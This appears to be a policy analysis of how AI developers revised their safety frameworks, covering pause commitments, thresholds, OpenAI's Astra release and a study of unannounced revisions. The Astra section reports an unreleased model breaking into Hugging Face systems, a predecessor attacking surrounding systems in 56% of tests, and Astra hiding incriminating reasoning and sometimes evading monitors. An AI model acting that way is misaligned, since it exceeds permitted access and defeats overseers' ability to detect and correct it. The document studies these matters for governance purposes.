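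Anthropic's use of version 3.4 shows that a developer can find it has crossed a vague threshold. This counts against the critics' strongest argument, that nobody can fail a threshold that is vague enough. To cross the threshold by doubling progress, Anthropic must find that AI is "plausibly" responsible for a "substantial" part of the increase and that further acceleration "seems likely". It could have used any of these judgements to put off the decision, but it declared the threshold met in November, while METR's estimates still allowed for a much smaller speed-up. Conscience was not the only possible motive, since companies selling shares have legal reasons to disclose risks. The vagueness does, however, prevent other people from establishing that the threshold has been crossed. METR had far more access than any ordinary reader, and for July it could say only that a crossing was plausible.

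Anthropic suggests in version 3.4 that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. The entry-level researcher test had been one such earlier threshold, though it was not easy to measure.

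## Changes to what companies promise to do at a threshold

A company can keep a threshold the same but change what it promises to do when a model reaches it. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development if a model reached a threshold before the required safeguards were ready. By November 2026, when Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI research had been met, the policy no longer contained that promise.

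A change like this governs only future decisions, but it also reduces what readers can infer from older safety claims. Someone who read in 2024 that a Claude model was below a threshold could combine this with Anthropic's policy and conclude that the company would stop if a later model crossed the threshold without safeguards in place. The change doesn't affect whether the statement about the 2024 model is true, but the conclusion no longer follows.

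### A missed deadline

When Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy in October 2024, it listed where it had not met the letter of the old one. The old policy called for tests every three months, and the latest round had finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra days had improved the tests by letting its staff draw out more of the models' abilities. The new policy clarified how to count the interval and extended it to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

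The delay was three days, and the new rule extended the interval between tests from three months to six. A separate rule called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, so the three-month rule was mainly there to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Anthropic's rough estimate at the time was that these gains were equivalent to tripling effective compute each year. That is a factor of 1.3 over three months (3^0.25) and 1.7 over six (3^0.5), so the longer interval allowed only a little more progress to go unnoticed.

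The old policy also asked for a safety margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, which would easily have covered the extension's factor of 1.7. But Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict the margin with confidence. It had relied on observed trends and rough predictions instead, so the margin was unproven in that domain.

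Some tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. Leaving these out makes it too easy to rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It did not relax the standard in this case, and it began tracking the gaps.

Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better process for tracking compliance. Both may be sensible, but a more flexible rule is harder to break, so compliance with it is weaker evidence of care. A test finished five months after the previous one would have breached the old policy but is routine under the new one. Because Anthropic published its shortfalls alongside the new rule, readers can at least apply the old rule themselves.

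### Insiders and the ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic used to group its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 included a security standard meant to stop people from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves the standard covered. The old footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month.

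The amendment extended the exclusion to skilled employees who steal the weights without any government's help, perhaps for money, and to employees who work for a foreign state but have no great technical skill. After the change, Anthropic could meet its standard even if either kind of employee was able to take the weights.

On its policy page, Anthropic called this a minor revision and referred readers to the changelog without giving any further reason. A reasonable case for the change is that theft by employees who need access to the weights for their jobs is among the hardest kinds to prevent, and a standard that few companies could meet might be the wrong one for models that are only moderately dangerous.

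However, the non-binding plans for ASL-3 security that Anthropic published in October 2024 had included a programme against insider threats, simulated insider attacks, and a rule that several people must authorise access to the weights. The new footnote lowered what these measures had to achieve before Anthropic could say that it met the standard, but did not cancel any of them. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of using AI to search its development records for worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

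The timing makes the change hard to judge. Staff who were about to activate the standard must have had a good idea of how well their security would hold up against a skilled colleague. They may have been clarifying what the standard had always meant, or they may have found that they could not meet it, and the edit would look the same in either case. The standard had not yet taken effect, so the edit did not weaken any protection already in force, and a company that narrows a safeguard before activating it can truthfully say that it has never lowered one.

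### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic once called its policy a "public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped this language. The promise had never been absolute, and GovAI traces how the exceptions to it grew:

| Version | Default | Exception |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Pause unless the required safeguards are ready | An "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards imminent catastrophe |
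| 2.0 (October 2024) | Pause unless the required safeguards are ready | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Keep protections at about the current level | Anthropic adds stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead |

Version 2.0 already let Anthropic lower its safeguards in response to a careless competitor, although it promised to press the US government for action if it did so. Version 3.0 states this policy more openly, but it also changes what Anthropic must do when it does not know what its competitors are doing, which must be common, since companies keep many details of their security secret. Anthropic needed grounds for thinking that a competitor was careless before it could relax under version 2.0, but under version 3.0 it has to do more only if it has grounds for thinking that its competitors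 are careful or far behind.

Anthropic moved the strongest security requirements from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. These include a security level, defined by the American research organisation RAND, that would protect model weights from theft by powerful states. Anthropic still commits on its own to keeping ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. At the threshold for AI research, under version 3.0, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects.

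Anthropic describes the roadmap's contents as goals that it will openly grade itself on, not hard commitments. One of the first goals was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. On 2 April, 37 days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Starting a project is much easier than achieving the security it aims at, so how much the roadmap can replace the old requirements depends on how demanding its later goals are.

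Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

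Anthropic also thought it could not meet the higher requirements alone. It cited RAND's judgement that the strictest security level is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy. It preferred to restructure the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

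In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Every company has that freedom, and the earlier language had been valuable because it appeared to limit Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) presented it as having stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the new version also contains a clause that allows OpenAI to require less.

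The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own requirements if it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledges the adjustment publicly, and stays more protective than the other developer.

The last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its competitor's level. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of misuse attempts and the competitor's stop 50%, OpenAI could lower its own to 51% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent this, but it gets weaker as the competitor's safeguards do, because OpenAI can argue that one more source of dangerous help makes little difference if anyone can already get it elsewhere.

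The promise of a public acknowledgement is useful because outsiders would know that OpenAI had relaxed its requirements and why. But under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI has no duty to announce that a competitor's release affected this ordinary judgement, so it could become more lenient because of a competitor without using the clause.

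The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version better organised than the old one and welcomed its attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that the sections on safeguards do not say how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without a stated level of assurance, outsiders would also struggle to measure how much OpenAI had relaxed a requirement under the clause.

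Conversely, Anthropic promises in version 3.0 to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a similar cost.

### Astra and the unwritten Critical standard

OpenAI's framework gave examples of the safeguards a model with High capability needs, but none for Critical capability. At the Critical level, it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

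Astra made the issue unavoidable in the summer of 2026. OpenAI was already dealing with a separate incident, in which one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports an explanation from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

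| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's verdict on Astra | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new verdict | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Critical | Described the safeguards it thought this level required |
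| 3 September | Critical | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, but the framework used the word "halt". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that some training and testing of Astra continued in August, in environments that met the new controls, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused.

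In OpenAI's defence, the framework requires a halt only for models that have reached the Critical level. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, the framework requires extreme caution and extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI did add safeguards in August. When it declared Astra Critical, it had already specified what it thought the level required, so it did not have to halt. If it had declared Astra Critical 25 days earlier, on 7 August, it would have had to stop all work on the model until it had written the standard.

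OpenAI had good reasons to take time over the verdict. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known security flaws, but it might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws, and experts had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

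The safeguards that OpenAI then described are meant to keep attackers from using Astra for serious cyberattacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. During training and testing, software inspects the model's internal activity at every step and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that nothing is wrong. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

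These measures were expensive, and some addressed weaknesses that OpenAI might not have known about before the Hugging Face incident. A standard written in 2025 could easily have missed those weaknesses. But the consequence was result-informed, in the sense used for tests, because the people who wrote the standard in August 2026 knew what Astra could do, which protections they could build quickly, and that the company wanted to release the model.

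It also lacks pass marks. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and that its standard for the model's own conduct must be very high, then reported how well Astra had done. In tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on the 59% refused by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The true risk should be lower because OpenAI has other layers of defence, including filters and limits on who can use the most advanced features. Because OpenAI set no bar in advance, readers have only its judgement that the combination was sufficient.

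The results for the model's own conduct are similarly hard to judge. In 56% of cases in one test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra also sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI pushed it to. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. If OpenAI had set a minimum detection rate for Critical models beforehand, readers could have checked whether Astra's monitors still met it.

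On 18 August, OpenAI wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", which Constantin described as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November. Its list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November includes new rules for model behaviour and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from research to release but did not replace the framework. The Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, explains how OpenAI's practices fit new legal requirements and states that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

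OpenAI therefore seems to have developed, declared and released a Critical model under a framework whose entry for that level is still an instruction to halt until someone writes the standard. It had said only that it expected to update the framework first, so strictly speaking it did not break a promise. But the safeguards it now uses in place of that standard are described in blog posts and a system card, which OpenAI can change without amending its policy, and the framework does not specify what the next Critical model will need.

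### Disputes over unchanged wording

Sometimes a company and its critics read the same sentence differently, and the company acts on its own reading. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour by the model itself, before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. The next column, which describes the danger, mentions a model that also has long-range autonomy (the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction) and could get around OpenAI's monitoring.

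The mention of autonomy could either explain why every High model needs these safeguards or limit them to High models that are also autonomous. The difference became important in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics took the first, stricter reading, and OpenAI took the second.

Other passages in the framework partly support the critics. In its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model has High capability in any tracked category, without mentioning a second ability. But OpenAI may argue in such a report that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously, so a lack of autonomy could have been a good reason for needing few safeguards. On the stricter reading, OpenAI would still have had to make that argument in a report and let the Safety Advisory Group assess it.

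A similar dispute arose over the meaning of "public deployment" in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all publicly deployed models, but they cover internal models only if Anthropic determines that these could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. A model that only some outsiders can use fits neither category well. If a limited release does not count as public, Anthropic has much more freedom to decide whether a report must cover the model. In May 2026, Anthropic refined its rules for updating the risk assessment of individual models between reports.

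Comparing versions of a policy would not reveal either kind of reinterpretation, because the disputed wording does not change. A company that thinks its wording is ambiguous could settle what it means before it has a model affected by the answer, since after that even a correct reading looks self-serving.

### Whether the promises were binding

Many people had understood Anthropic's pause commitment as binding, and GovAI reports that some of them lost trust in the company after version 3.0. GovAI agrees that Anthropic had given the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would influence other companies and future laws, so it wanted outsiders to take the commitments seriously. People who did so may have worried less about the company's next model, or put less effort into demanding outside controls.

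Both companies can answer that they had always reserved the right to revise their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called itself a "living document" in its first lines, and Anthropic used the same phrase to defend version 3.0. Anthropic's policy also had its exception for careless competitors. This answers the charge that the companies had no right to change their policies, but it does not justify any particular change. The exception also did little to inform the public, because Anthropic had put it in a footnote while describing the policy as a whole as a public commitment.

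According to GovAI, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" its biggest change. By describing the commitments as "implied", he concedes part of the critics' case. Some critics go further and argue that the old commitment was stronger than he and Anthropic now suggest.

The better argument for the change is that the old promise distorted Anthropic's judgments about whether its models had crossed a threshold. If crossing a threshold could force a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that no model has crossed it. Karnofsky and Anthropic think it is easier to describe risks honestly when the description does not trigger a pause. Anthropic's later conduct gives this view some support. Under the old policy, it relied on a staff survey and follow-up conversations to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6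 was below the threshold for AI research. Nine months later, under the new policy, it declared a much higher threshold met while the evidence was still uncertain.

The same two events can also support the critics. If Anthropic had reached its November verdict under version 2.2, it would have had to have the corresponding safeguards in place, pause, or argue publicly for using its exception. Anthropic became more willing to announce that it had crossed a threshold after such an announcement required much less of the company. The extra candour helps readers who want accurate information about AI progress, but it does not make up for the loss to those who counted on the threshold to stop something.

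Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that strict commitments don't always misfire. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It concludes that targets should be ambitious but achievable. But a company judges for itself what is achievable, and it may not know until it tries. If Anthropic had been free to replace the ASL-3 requirements with easier goals, it might have built weaker filters.

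The GovAI analysis, which gives its two authors' personal views, takes a position between the critics and Anthropic. They disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because they thought dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, and so fallen behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. The third option, which they preferred, was to drop the commitment and explain why. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused.

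If those doubts were right, the old commitment gave people false reassurance, and removing it made Anthropic's policy more accurate. The GovAI analysis also sees value in the Risk Reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed, but it argues that a report cannot replace a pause as a warning. Stopping work at great sacrifice shows that a company believes the danger is real, and publishing a worrying report while carrying on will not get the same reaction.

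They also think that Anthropic could have promised more without cooperation from competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level. If the main obstacle is that acting alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, they argue, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Their greatest concern about other companies is that they will copy the weaker commitments but not the reports.

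The Astra episode is some evidence against the idea that competition makes every unilateral pause unrealistic. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, held its largest run for longer and accepted higher computing costs, without waiting for its competitors to do the same. This does not show that Anthropic's old commitment was practical at the highest levels, because OpenAI's pause was short and Anthropic was worried about security requirements that might take years to meet. But Anthropic could have kept a promise of a short, limited pause even if it could not keep the larger one.

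## Which changes readers can see and what the law requires

When a company revises its safety framework, most readers rely on its own announcement or changelog to find out what changed. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that readers could not fully identify about two thirds of the significant changes from these accounts.

### How Zhu counted silent changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and their accounts of each revision. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced twelve of their revisions in detail: four by xAI, two each by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each by OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver. These revisions involved 710 commitments, including those the revisions added.

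A commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the scope of the commitment, its threshold or trigger, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Rewording a commitment at the same strength is not material. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material, but dropping one that follows "for example" is not, because such items only illustrate the commitment.

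For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone.

| Category | What the reader would learn | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announced | That this commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta wrote that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Partly announced | That something in this area changed, but not how | Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence", when it had extended the interval between reviews from six months to twelve |
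| Silent | Nothing about this commitment | OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling external research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation |

The silent revision rate has a strict form, which counts partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

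Anthropic made 86 material changes when it moved from version 2.2 of its policy to version 3.0. It announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The share of unannounced changes is 67% if partly announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 31% if they don't (the lenient rate). One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

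| Revision | Words in the account | Separate items | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
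| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across these eight revisions, 252 of 392 material changes (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, so Zhu left its 88 material changes out of the rates. Counting them as silent would raise the figures to 71% and 43%.

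The rates also depend on how finely one divides a framework into commitments. If a developer mentions a topic only in general terms, splitting one commitment into three can turn one silent change into three. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was by far the longest, but it left out most of the changes. Zhu argues that the number of separate items matters more than length, because the strict rate tended to be lower when a developer listed more items (a correlation of −0.58). But the correlation weakens to −0.13 if we divide the number of items by the number of material changes, and eight revisions are too few to settle whether Zhu is right.

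Redlines are more clearly useful. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. Zhu found five material changes between versions 3.0 and 3.1, and the redline marked all of them. Readers with only Anthropic's written summaries would have fully identified three of the five.

### Weakened commitments

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If we count those as strengthenings, the share falls to 48%. Zhu also coded changes as weakenings if they both strengthened and weakened a commitment. Without these mixed cases, the 75% falls to 70%.

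The 75% and 48% figures don't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because they count a minor change the same as a dropped promise to pause. Expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index judged some of the most important promises directly. They said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

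Weakenings were also harder to see. On the strict reading, 70% of them were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers therefore seem to mention the two kinds of change about equally often, but they are less likely to make clear that a change is a weakening than that it is a strengthening.

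Zhu's significance test for the strict comparison (p = 0.022) treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision share one account and probably the same writers. In a rougher check that compares whole revisions, weakenings were more often silent than strengthenings in seven of the eight. If either direction were equally likely, seven or more would occur about 4% of the time (9/256). Some of the seven are weak evidence, though. Anthropic's version 3.0 contained only four strengthenings, and the gap there was two percentage points.

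None of this shows that anyone meant to hide a change. Zhu draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that specialisation kept people at NASA from seeing how their small deviations added up. Similarly, people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and overlook individual commitments. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why weakenings are less visible. Companies may prefer to talk about what they add, or the writers may be more enthusiastic about their new ideas.

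### How reliable the coding is

Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, and no person other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well with Zhu on whether a change was material and whether it was a weakening. Their agreement on whether the developer had announced the change was 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

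Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced. After Zhu re-examined 249 disputed commitments and revised the coding, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore less sensitive to recoding, but it still depends on how one divides up the commitments.

One of Zhu's main examples shows how much the coding depends on judgement. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind. Zhu paired this promise with a passage in version 2.0, where Anthropic promised only to "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and coded the change as a silent weakening. But version 2.2 still contained a separate promise to pause training, and another reader might have paired the original promise with that one.

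Zhu also had no comparison group. Companies in other regulated industries may leave out just as much when they revise their standards.

### Edits under an unchanged label

A company can also replace a document without giving it a new version number. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname, a repaired link or different punctuation.

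Meta's changes were more serious. It published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025, and by 28 March it had changed the file but kept the version number. The original covered models that would "match or" exceed the most capable ones available, and Meta deleted "match or". If the best existing model and Meta's new model both scored 80 on some measure, the framework would have covered the new model before the edit but not after it. Two people could therefore both cite version 1.1 accurately and disagree about which models it covered. Meta also changed what would trigger its promise not to release a model, from a catastrophic outcome to a "threat scenario".

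Sometimes a company keeps a changelog but takes down the old texts. The changelog for Anthropic's second policy document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but only the latest was available when Zhu looked. In the March 2026 entry, Anthropic wrote that it had revised its risk tiers in all four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". Readers can't tell from this whether the tiers became stricter, and they have no earlier text to compare.

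Anthropic handled corrections to its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview much better. It dated the report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), 7 April 2026 and added a changelog three days later. In the changelog, Anthropic clarified that it had tested only one key component of its monitoring system against simulated evasion, not the full system, and that some statements about future risks covered only problems like those it had found in Mythos Preview. Both corrections narrowed Anthropic's claims about a model that some customers were already using. Anthropic identified each affected section and said what had changed, so readers who had relied on the original could tell what to reconsider. However, the changelog doesn't quote the old wording, so only someone who saved the first version can see how misleading it was.

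Outsiders do some of this checking. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, on its site Watchtower. Watchtower can alert people to a change soon after it happens, whereas Zhu's study shows how common such changes are. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, The Midas Project objects that recent laws leave companies to write and check their own safety frameworks.

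Edits also make ratings of frameworks outdated. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Anthropic's 34% is for a policy it replaced about two months after the study appeared, so it doesn't apply to version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues also noted that some commitments had weakened, and that without changelogs outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation.

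### What three sets of rules require

California, New York and the European Union all have rules for what a developer must do when it changes its framework. California's rules come from Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and New York's come from the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European rules are in a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

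| | California: SB 53 | European Union: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | A material modification | Any update | A material modification |
| What the developer must provide | The new framework and a justification | The new framework, with a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why it changed | The new framework and a justification |
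| Who receives it | The public | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public in some cases | The public |
| Deadline | 30 days | Five business days after the developer confirms the update | 30 days |
| Must the developer list every change? | No | Not explicitly | No |
| Start | January 2026 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027 |

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. Large developers are those that use very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. An Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standard for what developers disclose. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification", so developers must decide for themselves whether a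 change counts as one.

The 30-day deadline can also come too late for readers. Suppose a developer raises a threshold on 1 June, releases a model under the new threshold on 10 June and publishes the revised framework on 1 July. It would have met the deadline, but for three weeks the public would have judged the model by the outdated framework. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases the model, and that summary might reveal the new threshold. This section of the law doesn't require the developer to keep the old framework online.

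The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Stelling and colleagues report that fines can reach $1 million per violation, but they consider it unclear what would count as a violation.

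**The European Union.** The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a changelog covering every update to a framework, however small. As Zhu argues, a vague entry might satisfy this requirement because the Code doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. But under the Code, readers should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. The AI Office could therefore reasonably conclude that a changelog fails to describe how a framework changed if it leaves out a weakened threshold.

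The AI Office receives the full, unredacted framework. The public receives a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore calculate Zhu's rates for every company that signed, while outsiders might not see the changelog. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

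The Code also covers changes in the evidence for older claims, which neither state's rules on revising frameworks address. Developers must give the AI Office a report on each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have seriously undermined this explanation. One of the Code's examples is a development that undermines the validity of the tests. If a company had relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified to argue that a model was safe, it could have had to revise its report after OpenAI's audit of that benchmark and record how and why it did so.

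The rules for AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). There has been little time to see how strictly the Commission will interpret the Code.

New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that it closely follows California's law. The sentence about revisions in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) is nearly identical to California's. The main difference is that New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail", which would give readers more to compare between versions. In May, a state senator introduced a bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), to set minimum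 standards for the frameworks themselves.

The federal government may challenge both state laws. An executive order from President Trump directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes these two as potential "prime targets".

### Which document the law covers

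A company may have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes itself as the company's framework under California law and its public summary under the European Code. OpenAI promises to record any material update to this document, and the reasons for it, in a changelog within 30 days. Its better-known Preparedness Framework is a separate document. If California accepts this division, OpenAI could rewrite the Preparedness Framework without having to publish a justification, as long as the *Frontier Governance Framework* stayed the same.

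Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework contains a promise that closely follows California's wording, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is the document most people read. Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in the policy on 8 July 2026 and made the matching change in the framework on 24 July.

Zhu found that the strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before California's law took effect and 67% for the five after it, so the law does not appear to have made companies more open. But the five include Anthropic's version 3.0, which may not be the document that the law governs, and the comparison would be weak anyway with so few revisions.

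### Should companies have to list every change?

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change to a commitment and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. They would provide this list in addition to the justification the laws already require. A company can explain at length why it made its policy more flexible without saying which promises it dropped.

The work seems modest. Anthropic would have needed 86 entries for version 3.0. At 40 words each, they would total about 3,400 words, a quarter of the length of the account it published. The companies covered by California's law have revenues above $500 million and should already know what they changed.

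A redline shows which words changed but does not state the direction of the change, so it doesn't quite satisfy the proposed duty, though Zhu suggests it would do so automatically and with even less work. In the redline for version 3.1, Zhu found two material changes whose direction Anthropic had not stated anywhere. A written list would help most after a complete rewrite such as version 3.0, where a redline would mark nearly every line and be much less helpful.

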